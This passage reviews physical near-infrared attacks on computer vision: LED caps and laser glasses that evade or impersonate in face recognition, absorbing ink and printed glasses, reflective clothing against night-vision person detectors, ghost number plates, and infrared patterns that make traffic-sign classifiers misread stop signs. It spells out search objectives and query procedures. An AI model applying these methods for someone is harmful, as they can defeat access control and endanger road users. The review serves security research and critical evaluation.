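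With 21 numbers, each step takes 22 queries, so 200 steps take 4,400, and each query has to return the exact distance. A lock that answers only yes or no doesn't reveal that distance. Zhou and colleagues did not test this version.

Wang, Liu and colleagues count the result as untargeted impersonation, with one attacker and four successful targets, and add that the simulated pictures don't look much like the physical ones. Calling it untargeted seems a little harsh, because each victim was chosen before the tuning began. Still, the victims came from a list of people the software already rated as similar to the volunteer, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an attacker needs one particular person's access.

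In the test of hiding from detection, the volunteer turned his head as far as he could in front of a camera for five seconds, and the software found no face in any frame. The frames all come from one clip of one person, so they are close to a single trial. Zhou and colleagues report no matching clip with the infrared lights off. An older detector loses a face that turns far enough to the side, so a control clip would have shown how many of the misses were due to the light.

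### A laser into the lens

Wang, Liu and colleagues, a group at the University of Kansas, went back to aiming at the camera. They named their attack Agile and used a small laser in a pair of glasses. A laser differs from a lamp in one respect that matters here. Its light has a very narrow range of wavelengths, so waves that have taken slightly different paths through the camera's lenses can still reinforce or cancel one another. For two parallel surfaces a distance $t$ apart, in glass with refractive index $n$, the reinforcement is strongest at angles $\theta$ where

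$$2nt\cos\theta = m\lambda,$$

with $m$ a whole number and $\lambda$ the wavelength. Each $m$ gives one bright ring. Real camera lenses are curved and there are several of them, so the formula only shows where rings come from. An ordinary lamp emits a broader mixture of wavelengths whose rings blur into one another.

The laser creates a bright central spot surrounded by rings in the image and makes the whole image less sharp. At low power, the pattern shifts the embedding slightly, which can be enough to match an outsider to an enrolled person. At higher power, it covers so much of the face that the software no longer recognises the wearer. Near the top of the power range that Wang, Liu and colleagues tried, the image was so overexposed that the detector found no face.

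The boundaries between these effects differ from person to person. A setting that lets one attacker dodge recognition may cause a false match for another or stop the system from detecting a face. This matters at the blacklist gates described earlier, which recognise the wearer if the power is too low and don't open if it is too high.

To test how well guessing would work, Wang, Liu and colleagues had five people try 190 power settings against FaceNet. On average, 18 of the settings (about 9.4%) let the wearer avoid recognition. An attacker can't find these by trying each setting in front of the camera, because an ineffective one will let the camera identify him.

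Targeted impersonation was far harder. Fifteen attackers tried all 190 settings against each of five faces, chosen at random from the same public collection that Zhou and colleagues used, for 2,850 attempts per target. They succeeded 0, 22, 17, 6 and 0 times. The highest rate for any target was 0.77%, and the overall rate was about 0.3%, or 45 successes in 14,250 attempts. (The paper prints 2.1% for the target with six successes, apparently a slip for 0.21%.) Counted by victim instead of by attempt, the success rate was 60%, because three of the five could be impersonated by at least one of the fifteen attackers when each tried every setting. Nobody could impersonate the other two because, as with the cap, every attacker started too far away.

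Posing as any enrolled user was much easier. In a database of 1,000 people, with MTCNN detecting faces and the DeepFace network recognising them, all fifteen attackers matched at least one user. In simulation, the same fifteen attackers, using fifteen laser settings, matched 722 of the 1,000 users under one measure of distance between embeddings, but only 181 and 370 under two others. The choice of distance measure can change the result by a factor of four with the same network.

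Anyone who repeats such a test should first count the matches with the laser off. A system that wrongly accepts one comparison in a thousand will match a stranger to somebody in a database of 1,000 with a probability of

$$1-(1-0.001)^{1000}\approx 63\%,$$

without any attack.

### How simulation narrows the search

Agile's main contribution is a way to find laser settings by simulation instead of guessing. The attacker first computes the laser pattern at each power and blends it into photographs of the possible attackers. The attacker runs these pictures through the recognition network, as if they had come from the camera, to learn which settings should work before approaching the real system. To dodge recognition, the attacker then chooses from a short list of settings.

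Impersonation involves many more combinations of attacker, target and power, and testing them all takes time, so Wang, Liu and colleagues use two filters to discard most of them early. The first removes pairs whose faces are too dissimilar for the attack to work. The second finds which parts of two face pictures contribute most to the network matching them, and keeps the pairs that look most promising under laser light. This leaves a small set of suggested attackers and settings to try in front of the camera.

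The blind trials against a target took 283.5 seconds on average, or about 1.5 seconds for each of the 190 settings. Wang, Liu and colleagues say that with the narrowed range an attack can reach, for example, an 80% success rate within 8 seconds. At the same pace, that is enough time to try five or six settings.

The laser is the same in both cases, but this 80% is far higher than the 0.77% because the simulation removes attempts that would fail, including whole pairs of people. This helps an attacker who can choose among many victims, but the simulation may return nothing for one who needs a specific victim. The 80% is also an illustrative figure from the paper's introduction, which doesn't tie it to a single goal or network.

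All of this assumes a white-box attacker who also knows the camera's parameters. Wang, Liu and colleagues report in their abstract that grey-box and black-box tests against commercial face recognition models "confirm the effectiveness" of the attack, but the abstract gives no success rates for them. A grey-box attacker has to simulate on a substitute network, and a black-box attacker has nothing to run the filters on for a particular target. The white-box figure therefore doesn't show how a commercial product would fare.

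### Distance, pose and exposure to the light

The laser works at close range. Wang, Liu and colleagues assume that it points directly at a camera 20 to 60 centimetres away and that the distance stays steady. These conditions fit a phone, a laptop or an entrance terminal, where people stop and look at a screen, but not a ceiling camera in a station. A narrower beam needs more accurate aim. If the wearer's head turns by one degree, the beam moves 9 millimetres at 50 centimetres and 9 centimetres at 5 metres. The cap doesn't have this problem, because its lights move with the head, but the spots still have to match a computed pattern as the face turns and the room light changes.

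Most entrance terminals also keep taking pictures until they recognise someone, so an outsider posing as an enrolled user can fail many times without consequence. But at a blacklist gate, a single picture that identifies the wearer ends the attempt.

Zhou and colleagues estimated how much light the cap threw on the skin with

$$p_{atk}=\frac{\eta\,p_{LED}}{\pi r^2},$$

where $p_{LED}$ is the electrical power of a lamp, $\eta$ the share of it that becomes light and $r$ the radius of the spot. The result was about 2,100 watts per square metre. They compared it with 1,413 for sunlight and called it 50% more. That sunlight figure applies above the atmosphere. Full sun at ground level delivers about 1,000 watts per square metre, and only about half of that is infrared, so the lit skin received roughly twice the total and four times the infrared of a bright summer noon.

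Near-infrared light can harm people by heating the skin and, above all, the eye, where they have no warning because they don't see the light and don't blink. It doesn't cause sunburn, which Zhou and colleagues worried about, because that comes from ultraviolet light. The usual international guideline for infrared at the eye is about 100 watts per square metre for exposures longer than 15 minutes. The estimate for the cap applies to the spot on the skin. The eye may receive much less, but with lamps a few centimetres away, the safety margin is not obvious.

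Because of the health risk, Zhou and colleagues did not recruit a larger group of volunteers, and their one experimenter rested for five minutes after every minute under the lights. Their battery could run a lamp for at least two hours. Someone hiding from street cameras would need it for that long, but no published test has lasted nearly as long.

When a laser is aimed at the camera, most of the light travels away from the wearer, so the people at risk are those on the other side, such as a guard standing next to the terminal. Wang, Liu and colleagues describe their low-power design as safe, and their university's laser safety committee approved the experiments. Yamada and colleagues give no exposure estimate for their goggles, which shine at whoever is talking to the wearer. An assessor testing a camera with real infrared sources needs somebody qualified in optical safety, but for many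 questions a simulated pattern added to recorded pictures is enough for a first look.

### Other kinds of light

Some newer attacks on face recognition still add light, but not near-infrared light. Fang and colleagues argued that an infrared-cut filter easily removes infrared spots and that the exposure harms the attacker's health, so they made the room lamps flicker faster than people can see. Many camera sensors read a picture row by row, so a lamp that switches on and off during the reading leaves light and dark stripes across the face. In their physical tests, the stripes hid faces from three detectors in 97.67% to 100% of trials. In a second attack, three recognition models accepted one person as another in every trial. This attack compares two pictures that both have stripes, so the attacker must also control the lamps when the legitimate user enrols, which few outsiders can do.

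*Omni-Angle Assault* (2025) also mounts its emitters on a hat, but uses ultraviolet light, and reports attacks without access to the model. Infrared-cut filters aren't designed to stop ultraviolet, although many block both. *ProjAttacker*, from the same year, uses a projector to put detailed patterns on the face. It argues that earlier physical attacks have difficulty impersonating several targets and often fail liveness checks, which test whether a real person is in front of the camera. In 2018 Zhou and colleagues had already suggested an infrared projector as the next step, because a projected image allows far more freedom than a few round spots.

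The closest near-infrared attack to that suggestion was on traffic signs. Zimmer and colleagues used an infrared torch to project patterns from a transparent film, and they describe their method as the first to achieve reliable targeted attacks in the infrared without a laser. If that claim is right, the 2018 results on four victims don't count as reliable. A flat, stationary sign is also a much easier surface than a face.

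## Cameras that supply their own infrared light

Night-vision security cameras carry their own near-infrared lamps, usually in a ring around the lens, and many face-login cameras do too. An infrared-cut filter can't protect these cameras, because it would block the light they need to take a picture. Their lamps also allow attacks that need no power, unlike the lamp and laser attacks described so far, because an attacker can use materials that reflect the camera's light back too strongly or absorb it.

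### Three ways to spoil the picture

The brightness $v$ of a pixel in such a camera is roughly

$$v=\min\big(255,\; g\,(\rho E+L)\big),$$

where $E$ is the camera's own light falling on the surface, $\rho$ is the amount that returns to the lens compared with a matt white surface, $L$ is light from any other source and $g$ is the exposure setting. Take $E=1$ and $g=240$. A forehead with $\rho=0.5$ then has a brightness of 120.

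An attacker can add light until pixels saturate. With $L=1$, the forehead's pixel value would be 360, but the scale stops at 255. Neighbouring pixels reach the same limit, so the detail between them disappears. An attacker can also absorb light with a coating. One with $\rho=0.1$ lowers the same spot to 24. The third option is a retroreflector, a material that returns light towards its source from almost any angle, as safety vests do. Because it doesn't scatter light in all directions, its $\rho$ can be far above 1, and it easily saturates the pixels.

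Automatic exposure can spread the effect of a bright patch to the rest of the image. If the patch makes the camera halve $g$, the forehead's pixel value drops from 120 to 60 even though the forehead itself has not changed.

Retroreflection works only when the lamp is close to the lens, because a retroreflector returns most light towards its source. It sends most sunlight back towards the sun rather than to the camera. An absorbing patch stays dark under any near-infrared light of the right wavelength, including daylight.

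Clothing also loses much of its visible detail in near-infrared images. Niu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Physics-Based Adversarial Attack on Near-Infrared Human Detector for Nighttime Surveillance Camera Systems*, photographed fabrics in colour and again at 850 nanometres, the usual wavelength of security lamps. At that wavelength the red, green and blue pixels respond almost equally, so the picture is grey. Most dyes also no longer affect how bright the fabric looks, so patterned clothes appear evenly pale.

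One hypothesis is that a picture with one channel and little variation makes the software harder to fool, because it gives an attacker less to manipulate. Niu and colleagues argue the opposite, that software trained on plain, pale clothing fails easily on anything else.

### Printed glasses

Cohen and Sharif (2023), in *Accessorize in the Dark*, tested the first view by attacking face recognition systems that take a near-infrared picture of a face and look for the same person among ordinary colour photographs on file. *The Invisible Threat* (2025), a study of attacks that show the camera a fake or altered face (presentation attacks), describes the difference between the two kinds of picture, or modality gap, as a main challenge for such systems.

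The software returns whichever enrolled person $c$ has the most similar embedding,

$$\hat c=\arg\max_c\;\cos\big(f(x),G[c]\big),$$

where $G[c]$ is the embedding of that person's stored photograph. Unlike a real door lock, the software applies no threshold and always names somebody. Dodging then means that another name comes first, and impersonation means that the chosen name does.

Cohen and Sharif computed grey patterns for the frames of a pair of glasses, which covered 8% of the picture. To dodge, they searched for the pattern $\delta$ that maximises

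$$-\cos\big(f(x+\delta),G[c_x]\big)+\max_{c\ne c_x}\cos\big(f(x+\delta),G[c]\big),$$

where $c_x$ is the wearer. This pushes the picture away from the wearer's own photograph and towards whoever is currently the closest wrong person. For impersonation they raised the similarity to the target, lowered the similarity to the wearer, and added a penalty for every other enrolled person who came within 0.2 of the target. The margin gives the attack some room for losses in printing. It raised simulated success against one model to 91.01%, from 84.37% for a search that only raised the similarity to the target.

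Cohen and Sharif attacked six models, mainly in a white-box setting. Five were variants of LightCNN, a face network that researchers often use for near infrared, and one of them had extra training to resist patches. The sixth was ResNeSt, a general image network trained on colour pictures. Without an attack, the models correctly identified 91.10% to 99.85% of pictures in CASIA NIR-VIS 2.0, a public collection with 725 people. Cohen and Sharif added three volunteers to this collection, who then wore the printed glasses in one dark room with infrared lamps around the camera.

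Each volunteer tried both goals against each model, and the researchers took ten pictures per attempt. Dodging succeeded in 98.33% of the pictures and impersonation in 77.77%. The ten pictures in an attempt aren't independent trials, because they show the same person in the same glasses. Impersonation worked in at least seven of the ten pictures for 14 of the 18 combinations of wearer, model and target, and in three or fewer for the other four. Against the model with extra training, one volunteer's impersonation succeeded in all ten pictures, one's in a single picture and one's in none. Dodging still caused that model to misidentify volunteers in 96.66% of pictures.

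The volunteers also wore plain frames when they enrolled, so the frames alone can't explain the failures. Patterns computed for one model and tried on another worked much less often. Between different LightCNN types, dodging with the printed glasses worked in 23% to 63% of pictures and impersonation in at most 37%. Impersonation never transferred to or from ResNeSt. The glasses are also easy to see, and Cohen and Sharif suggest that a person watching the camera could check for accessories.

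### Ink that absorbs the camera's light

In *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models*, Xie, Wen and colleagues (2025) set out to fool face recognition without knowing the model or using a visible pattern. They put patches of transparent ink on the skin. The ink absorbs near infrared, so it looks dark to the camera. It is hard to see in their photographs, but they report no test with observers.

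Since the ink can only darken, the search concerns the shape and position of the patches. Each attack uses four patches on areas such as the cheeks and forehead, leaving out the eyes and mouth. A patch has a centre $(x_i,y_i)$ and eight corner points at distances $l_{ij}$ from it, spaced 45 degrees apart:

$$p_{ij}=\big(x_i+l_{ij}\cos(j\theta),\; y_i+l_{ij}\sin(j\theta)\big),\qquad \theta=\tfrac{2\pi}{8}.$$

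A smooth curve joins the points. That makes 4 × (2 + 8) = 40 numbers to find.

Xie and colleagues found the patches by differential evolution, a search method that needs no access to a model's internals. The program starts with 40 random sets of patches and pastes each set onto a picture of the attacker. It records the model's probability for each enrolled person, mixes and alters the sets to produce new ones, and keeps the better of each old and new pair. It stops when an attack succeeds or after 200 rounds. The search can take about 8,000 queries, each of which must return probabilities, so it would fail against a lock that returns only yes or no, as would the query version of the cap attack.

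A patch that works as a flat black shape in a computer picture may fail on a real face, because inked skin still returns some light and the amount changes with the angle. Xie and colleagues therefore modelled the reflection as

$$r=r_0+\frac{B\,F\,S}{4\cos\alpha\,\cos\beta}.$$

$r_0$ is the light that skin scatters evenly. The fraction describes the skin's shine. In it, $B$ is how much of the skin's fine surface faces the right way to reflect the lamp's light into the camera, $F$ is the share of light that reflects at that angle, and $S$ is the loss where tiny bumps shade one another. $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the angles of the lamp and the camera. The program multiplies the original picture by $r$ and the light's intensity to predict what the camera will record.

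### How well the ink worked

The simulated tests used three public collections and four models (ResNeSt and three types of LightCNN). All four models identified every unaltered picture correctly. The table gives averages over the models, calculated from the published results. The figures for the glasses come from patterns computed on a different model from the one attacked.

| Collection (people) | Ink, dodging | Glasses, dodging | Ink, impersonation | Glasses, impersonation |
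|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA NIR-VIS 2.0 (725) | 83.6% | 38.6% | 53.0% | 5.4% |
| BUAA-VisNir (150) | 70.6% | 30.7% | 38.9% | 22.3% |
| Oulu-CASIA (80) | 83.3% | 43.5% | 63.5% | 30.1% |

(The paper's text gives 65.45% as the ink's average for dodging, but that is the average for both goals together. Dodging alone comes to about 79%, and impersonation to 51.77%.)

The comparison puts the glasses at a disadvantage because the ink search could query the target model thousands of times, while the glasses had to transfer from another model without any queries. The glasses also did far worse in this study than in the original one. With full knowledge of LightCNN and the CASIA pictures, Cohen and Sharif reached 90.92% for simulated impersonation, and Xie and colleagues got 26.19% from the same method. Some difference in settings must explain the gap, which Xie and colleagues don't mention, and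 it probably exaggerates the ink's lead.

For the physical test, Xie and colleagues filmed about 350 frames in 35 seconds while the wearer faced the camera, looked up and turned by up to 30 degrees. They mention volunteers without giving a number. The share of frames in which the attack succeeded was:

| Model | Optimised ink | Printed glasses | Ink in random places |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeSt | 95.42% | 100.00% | 90.91% |
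| LightCNN | 83.49% | 55.44% | 28.86% |
| LightCNN-DVG | 80.05% | 22.54% | 13.89% |
| LightCNN-Rob | 70.82% | 78.74% | 50.28% |

The averages are 82.46% for the optimised ink, 64.18% for the glasses and about 46% for the random ink. The 82.46% is a share of frames from a short video, so it is little evidence of how many people could use the method. The glasses had the highest rate on two of the four models. Almost any ink worked on ResNeSt, so that result is no evidence for the optimisation. Without ResNeSt, the optimised ink averages 78% and the random ink 31%, which is still a large difference. Xie and colleagues report no film of the same head movements without ink, which would have shown how often the models failed anyway.

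The skin model seems to matter most. Leaving it out and treating the patches as pure black reduced average success to about 45%, no better than ink in random places. Success against LightCNN fell from 83.49% to 18.50%.

The frame counts appear to measure dodging. Xie and colleagues also report the probability that each model gave to the wearer's true identity. In dodging attacks it fell from 1.00 to 0.32 for ResNeSt, from 0.59 to 0.38 for LightCNN, from 0.74 to 0.36 for LightCNN-DVG and from 0.55 to 0.36 for LightCNN-Rob. In impersonation attacks it fell to between 0.23 and 0.33 for all four models. But impersonation requires the target's probability to rise above everyone else's, and they don't report the target's probability, so physical impersonation with ink remains undemonstrated.

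Xie and colleagues tested only cameras that filter for 850 nanometres, and they think the ink might behave differently at 810. Both groups cite Apple's Face ID and Microsoft's Windows Hello as examples of near-infrared face login, but neither attacked them. Face ID also measures the depth of a face, which none of the tested models did.

### Clothing in front of a night-vision camera

Security cameras usually have to detect a whole person, and there is one measured test of clothing meant to prevent this. Niu and colleagues stuck retroreflective and light-absorbing tape to clothes so that parts of the body looked white or black to the camera. Their program divided a computer model of the body into 31 parts, fixed the head, hands and feet as black, and searched for the arrangement of black and white on the rest that most reduced the detector's confidence. Like the ink search, it used only the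 detector's outputs. Black retroreflective tape looks as bright to the camera as white tape does, so the clothes can look fairly ordinary to passers-by.

The detector was YOLOv5, a later relative of the one described earlier. Niu and colleagues defined success as

$$\text{ASR}=1-\frac{N_a}{N_0},$$

where $N_0$ is the number of correct detections without the attack and $N_a$ the number of people detected with it. They photographed a person from all sides at three distances. Success rose from 76.22% at 3 metres to 91.20% at 4 and 96.36% at 5, with an average of 87.93%. An all-white suit of the same tape, which served as a control object, averaged 31.52%. In ordinary clothes the detector found the person in 98.36% of pictures, so most of the effect came from the pattern.

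At close range, the absorbing tape no longer looked fully black, and the head and hands became easier to see. Niu and colleagues infer that the attack suits security cameras, which are usually farther away. That is plausible, but they took no measurements beyond 5 metres. They also don't say how many pictures they took or how many people wore the pattern.

In simulation, the same detector missed only 47% to 56% of people wearing the best patterns. Physical attacks don't usually beat their simulations by that much. The simulated bodies appeared in many poses and from many camera positions, which may have made the attack harder than in the physical tests.

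The simulation also gives some support to their view that training on near-infrared images makes software fragile. After they retrained the detector on 13,000 night-vision frames, the computed patterns' success rate rose to about 94%. But an all-black outfit also worked in 75.94% of cases, up from 0.72%, and random patterns worked in 79.80%. The frames showed only 13 people, so the detector may simply have learned what those people looked like. Retraining on more varied clothing might give a different result.

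### Lit hoods and reflective glasses

Designers were making clothing with infrared lamps well before these measurements. In 2023 the engineer Mac Pierce presented the Camera Shy Hoodie, which shines infrared light at cameras from lamps near the hood. Pierce told Vice's *This hacker hoodie uses surveillance camera parts to blind surveillance cameras* (2023) that he is targeting night-vision cameras. According to his explanation, repeated in PetaPixel's *‘Hacker Hoodie’ Blinds Surveillance Cameras with Infrared Light* (2023), the light overexposes the sensor, and the camera then loses the rest of the scene as it adjusts its exposure. The German label Urban Privacy makes a similar claim for its Urban Ghost coat. Co-designer Daniel Preuß concedes in Ynet's *Can fashion beat facial recognition* (2026) that no garment can guarantee immunity from surveillance.

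Infrared lamps around a hood may, in principle, hide the wearer's face from a camera that is recording near infrared, which usually means after dark. But they may leave the body and legs in view, which could be enough for a person detector to find the wearer.

Neither Pierce nor Urban Privacy appears to have published measurements with a stated camera, distance and number of trials. In July 2026 Digital Trends reported that the researcher Jennifer Bell objects that such products have had no independent real-world testing. Her objection covers the whole market, much of which relies on visible prints rather than infrared. The security expert Bruce Schneier worries in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (2026) that such products are "mostly security theater" and adds that even a tested garment could stop working after a software update.

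The closest thing to an independent test is a small, informal one by a journalist for the Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review*. She tried glasses from Reflectacles, whose products block, absorb or reflect infrared light. The glasses stopped her iPhone from recognising her, and a colleague had the same result with face login on a Windows computer. But a consumer security camera still sent a "human detected" alert when she walked past. These results are consistent, because face login needs the eyes, while a person detector can work from the rest of the body. The opposite results would be more useful to a wearer who wants to avoid surveillance, since the glasses blocked face login but not the camera's alert.

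### Number plates

Plate readers have the same weakness, and drivers already exploit it. British number plates have a retroreflective background, and many readers light it with near infrared so that the dark characters stand out. The UK government's announcement *Crackdown on illegal number plates with new government funded roads policing team* describes "ghost plates" as plates with a transparent film that makes the registration undetectable to cameras. The film reflects the camera's infrared light and effectively blinds it, according to a parliamentary group's report, as described in Auto Express' *Ghost numberplates are allowing criminals and terrorists travel undetected*.

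Gurney, Rhead and colleagues studied how the components of a number plate affect its image, in the laboratory and in the field, after police forces noticed that number plate readers performed unevenly. *The Effect of Retro-reflectivity and Reflectance of UK Number Plates* reports that a plate's retroreflection in infrared can differ significantly from its performance in visible light, so an officer who checks a plate with an ordinary torch may not notice that it reflects infrared poorly.

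In September 2026, Auto Express' *New AI ANPR camera tech exposes UK 'ghost' number plate epidemic* reported a trial by the manufacturer MAV Systems of cameras that compare infrared and colour pictures. One camera near the Dartford Crossing flagged more than 1,000 ghost plates in a day. That count can't be converted into a rate without the number of vehicles that passed and a check for false alarms. The widely repeated estimate of one vehicle in 15 doesn't give the rate of ghost plates either, because it covers all plates that "could be modified in some way" (Lancefield, 2025, *Crackdown on ghost number plates urged over threat to ‘national security’*), including cloned plates, which plate readers can read normally.

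No published test seems to measure what share of ghost plates a particular plate reader misses at known distances and angles. Police in Greater Manchester look for ghost plates with a handheld infrared viewer, a practice that the College of Policing's *Identifying ghost license plates* (2025) lists as "Untested".

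## Near-infrared light on traffic signs

Unlike number-plate readers, most driving cameras have no infrared lamp, but those without an infrared-cut filter record any near infrared shone on the road ahead. An attacker can use this to change how a traffic sign looks to a car while the driver sees nothing unusual. Between 2021 and 2026, researchers went from dazzling car cameras to making software read a stop sign as a speed limit of their choice. All these tests on signs used research software rather than a car's own.

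### Why some carmakers leave the filter out

Cost is one of the reasons mentioned earlier. In *I Can See the Light* (2021), Wang, Yao and colleagues gave prices of about $1,000 for a car camera and $100 to $150 for a filter. Adding filters would therefore raise the cost of the cameras by 10% to 15% on a car with at least six of them. Those look like prices for single items, and a carmaker that orders millions would presumably pay far less.

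Vision in low light is a better reason. According to Wang and colleagues, the front and side cameras of the Tesla Model 3 have clear pixels in place of the usual green ones. Clear pixels collect near infrared as well as every colour, so the camera can use shorter exposures at night. Moonlight and halogen headlamps both contain a lot of near infrared. The advantage is probably shrinking, because white LED headlamps and street lamps emit almost none.

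### Lights aimed at the car

Wang and colleagues tested a whole Tesla Model 3. When they put infrared lamps in a model traffic light about 30 centimetres tall, the car's screen displayed a red light. With brighter lamps, it also displayed a stop line. This worked from up to about 10 metres away. In another test, they blinded two of the three forward cameras and shone infrared light at the third. The screen displayed two vehicles and a pedestrian where there was only one vehicle. The car warned its driver only when all three cameras were blinded.

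They also drove a research car through an indoor car park while it worked out its position from camera images. Infrared lamps blinking on the walls and floor broke the calculated route into separate pieces, one of which wrongly showed the car rising into the sky.

These demonstrations did not include success rates, and none involved a traffic sign. The attacker also had to keep a light on a small camera in a moving car, which gets harder with speed and vibration. An attacker who lights a sign instead doesn't need to track it, because it stays still.

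### A laser spot that makes a sign misread

The researchers behind *Invisible Reflections* (2024) shone a round infrared laser spot on stop signs and 25 mph signs. Their program simulated the spot on a picture of the sign and searched over four numbers, namely its position $(u,v)$, diameter $D$ and power $P$:

$$\min_{u,v,D,P}\; \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[f_s\big(t(x_{u,v,D,P})\big)\big].$$

Here $x_{u,v,D,P}$ is the picture with the spot, $t$ is a random change of brightness, angle or noise, and $f_s$ is the software's confidence in the correct sign. The search lowers that confidence without targeting a particular wrong answer.

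Indoors, the computed spots made every model misread or miss the sign in every trial. Spots in random places almost never worked on the stop sign, but on the speed-limit sign they succeeded in 10% to 100% of trials, depending on the model. The model with the 100% rate performed poorly even without the spots, with an average precision of 18.3%.

The team then drove a camera towards the signs from 12 metres away at 5, 8 and 13 km/h. The software misread 80% to 100% of the frames, by day and by night, though the daytime light was only about 980 lux, which is dim for outdoors. In the night drives it misread 99% to 100% of the frames of the speed-limit sign, but its reading matched the one in the simulation in at most 31%, so the attacker couldn't reliably choose the reading. Laser light forms a grainy speckle on the sign that changes with the viewing angle, and small differences in the speckle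 were apparently enough to change the reading.

The attack was also sensitive to distance against one detector, YOLOv3. A spot computed for a camera 6 metres away hid the stop sign in every trial at that distance, but in none at 4, 5 or 7 metres.

### Shadows in infrared light

Zimmer and colleagues (2025) gave the attacker far more to adjust. Dark squares printed on the transparent film in front of their lamp keep the infrared light off parts of the sign. The sign therefore has two kinds of area. In the shadowed squares the camera records only the ambient light, and everywhere else it records ambient and infrared light together. With a mask $P$ that is 1 in the shadows and 0 elsewhere, the picture is

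$$x' = P\cdot x + (1-P)\cdot IR(x).$$

$IR(x)$ is the colour shift described earlier, which adds a share $\rho_c$ of the red channel's value to each colour channel $c$. If the shares are 0.5 for red, 0.2 for green and 0.3 for blue, infrared light changes a pixel on the red part of a stop sign from (120, 30, 30) to (180, 54, 66). The same pixel keeps its original values in shadow, so the edge between lit and shadowed areas is easy to see. A pixel on a black digit barely changes, from (10, 10, 10) to (15, 12, 13). The pattern therefore shows up on red and white areas and almost disappears on black ones.

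To obtain a chosen reading $t$, the program minimises

$$L = \max_{i\neq t} f_i(x') - f_t(x'),$$

where $f_i$ is the probability that the classifier gives to sign $i$. If it gives 0.70 to "stop" and 0.20 to the chosen speed limit, $L$ is 0.50. Once $L$ falls below zero, the chosen sign has the highest probability and the attack has worked.

The search needs no access to the inside of the classifier. It starts with $k$ squares in random positions. In each round it moves some of them to new random positions, queries the classifier and keeps the change only if $L$ has dropped. The number of squares that it moves in round $i$ of at most $Q$ is

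$$k(i)=\left\lceil \frac{k}{2}\, e^{\frac{i}{Q}\ln\frac{2}{k}} \right\rceil.$$

With 192 squares, the search moves 96 at the start, 10 halfway through and one at the end, so it finds a rough pattern first and then refines it. On 32-by-32-pixel pictures, attacks using squares two pixels wide succeeded in 88.4% of cases on average, compared with 83.3% for single pixels and 75.5% for squares four pixels wide.

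At 10 lux, the search needed on average about 28 queries to make the classifier read a German speed limit sign as the highest limit, and 376 to make it read a stop sign as a speed limit. These query counts are small, but the search needs the classifier's probabilities, which a car's dashboard doesn't display.

### Results by light, distance and speed

Making the classifier read a stop sign as a chosen speed limit was the hardest task, probably because the two signs look so different. In simulation with German signs, the attack worked in 76% of cases at 10 lux, 69% at 2,000 lux and 15% at 4,000 lux. When any wrong reading counted as a success, the rate was still 68% at 4,000 lux. American signs were easier to attack, perhaps because the classifier for them had fewer signs to choose from.

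For the physical tests, Zimmer and colleagues made ten patterns for each goal and averaged the search over changes in angle, distance, brightness and motion blur. The high success rates reported earlier for the basement and the car park were measured with the camera 4 metres in front of the sign and 2 metres to the side. When the researchers moved the indoor camera to distances of up to 9 metres, and half a metre to the left or right, the average success rate stayed above 90% in almost every position. It fell at one steep angle and in positions where the lamp's reflection was prominent on the sign. Outdoors, an attempt to get a yield sign classified as a priority-road sign worked in 70% of cases.

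They then mounted the camera in a car and drove towards the sign from 30 metres away. The table gives the share of frames in which the attack had its intended effect.

| Goal | 10 km/h | 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit read as a chosen lower one | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Speed limit read as a chosen higher one | 93.7% | 90.0% |
| Stop sign read as a speed limit | 96.3% | 84.5% |
| Sign read as any other sign | 84.8% | 84.4% |
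| Sign not detected | 79.8% | 85.7% |

Causing any misreading should be easier than causing a chosen one, yet it has the lower success rate in most of these comparisons. A likely explanation is that each figure comes from very few drives. The 99.4% is 162 of 163 frames in a single video, which is good evidence that the misreading stayed steady during one approach but little evidence of how often other approaches would give the same result. For safety reasons, no test went above 30 km/h.

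Zimmer and colleagues' transfer test only partly supports their argument that an attacker doesn't need to query the target's classifier because patterns carry over from one model to another. Patterns computed on one of four classifiers fooled the other three in 56% to 77% of cases, but any wrong reading counted as a success. For hiding a sign from a detector, the transfer rate was about 93%. They report no transfer rate for making a classifier give a reading the attacker chose, although this ability is what distinguishes their attack.

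### A spinning display in front of the sign

In June 2026 Kühr and colleagues moved the light source to the sign. Their spinning bar of infrared lights uses persistence of vision, like rotating advertising displays, to draw a full circle or two sectors of a circle. The attacker can remotely switch the lights on for a particular car and change the shape. The spinning blades are nearly transparent when the lights are off, but someone has to mount them on the sign, where they can be found.

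The attacker uses simulation to choose where to place the display. For each point on a grid, a program pastes the display onto a photograph of the sign, varies the brightness, scale and viewing angle, and counts how often the classifier misreads the sign. The program needs only the classifier's top prediction.

The researchers filmed each arrangement for 30 seconds with a stationary camera and counted the misread frames. These are the results for a full circle 30 centimetres across, on two standard image networks they had trained on German signs.

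| Sign and position of the display | Network | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m | 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, computed position | ResNet-50 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Stop sign, computed position | ConvNeXt small | 41% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Stop sign, deliberately poor position | ResNet-50 | 1% | 5% | 86% | 100% |
| Stop sign, deliberately poor position | ConvNeXt small | 0% | 0% | 1% | 63% |
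| 30 km/h sign, computed position | ResNet-50 | 3% | 77% | 100% | 56% |
| 30 km/h sign, computed position | ConvNeXt small | 4% | 84% | 100% | 100% |

With the lights off, both networks read both signs correctly in every frame, so the mounting alone didn't cause the errors. The computed position mattered a great deal at 5 and 10 metres. At 20 metres, a badly placed circle fooled ResNet-50 just as often as one in the computed position, presumably because the sign looks so small from there that the glow covers much of it either way.

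Ten other models were tested on the same recordings of the stop sign. At 5 metres, the circle fooled each of them in at most 8% of frames. At 15 metres, it fooled eight of them in every frame and the other two almost never, though one of the eight also made errors with the lights off. A car would therefore often read the sign correctly only at the last moment. That may be early enough for a speed limit but not for a stop sign, because a car at 50 km/h needs about 14 metres to brake to a halt on a dry road.

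At night, with headlights on the sign, the attack was stronger at close range. At 5 metres, the circle on the 30 km/h sign fooled the two networks in 100% and 88% of frames, up from 3% and 4%. The camera's longer exposure in the dark spreads the glare further.

For the driving test, Kühr and colleagues fixed a 15-centimetre display to the 30 km/h sign and approached it five times in an indoor car park, at 10 km/h or less. The average share of misread frames ranged from 39% to 84% across seven classifiers. In single drives, it ranged from 23% to 98%.

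The attacker can choose the shape of the light but has not been shown to control how the sign is misread. The most common misreading was "no vehicles", a German sign that is a plain white disc with a red rim. A 30 km/h sign looks very similar when a bright circle covers the number. On the stop sign, the errors in camera tests differed from those in the simulation.

### Whole cars, maps and other sensors

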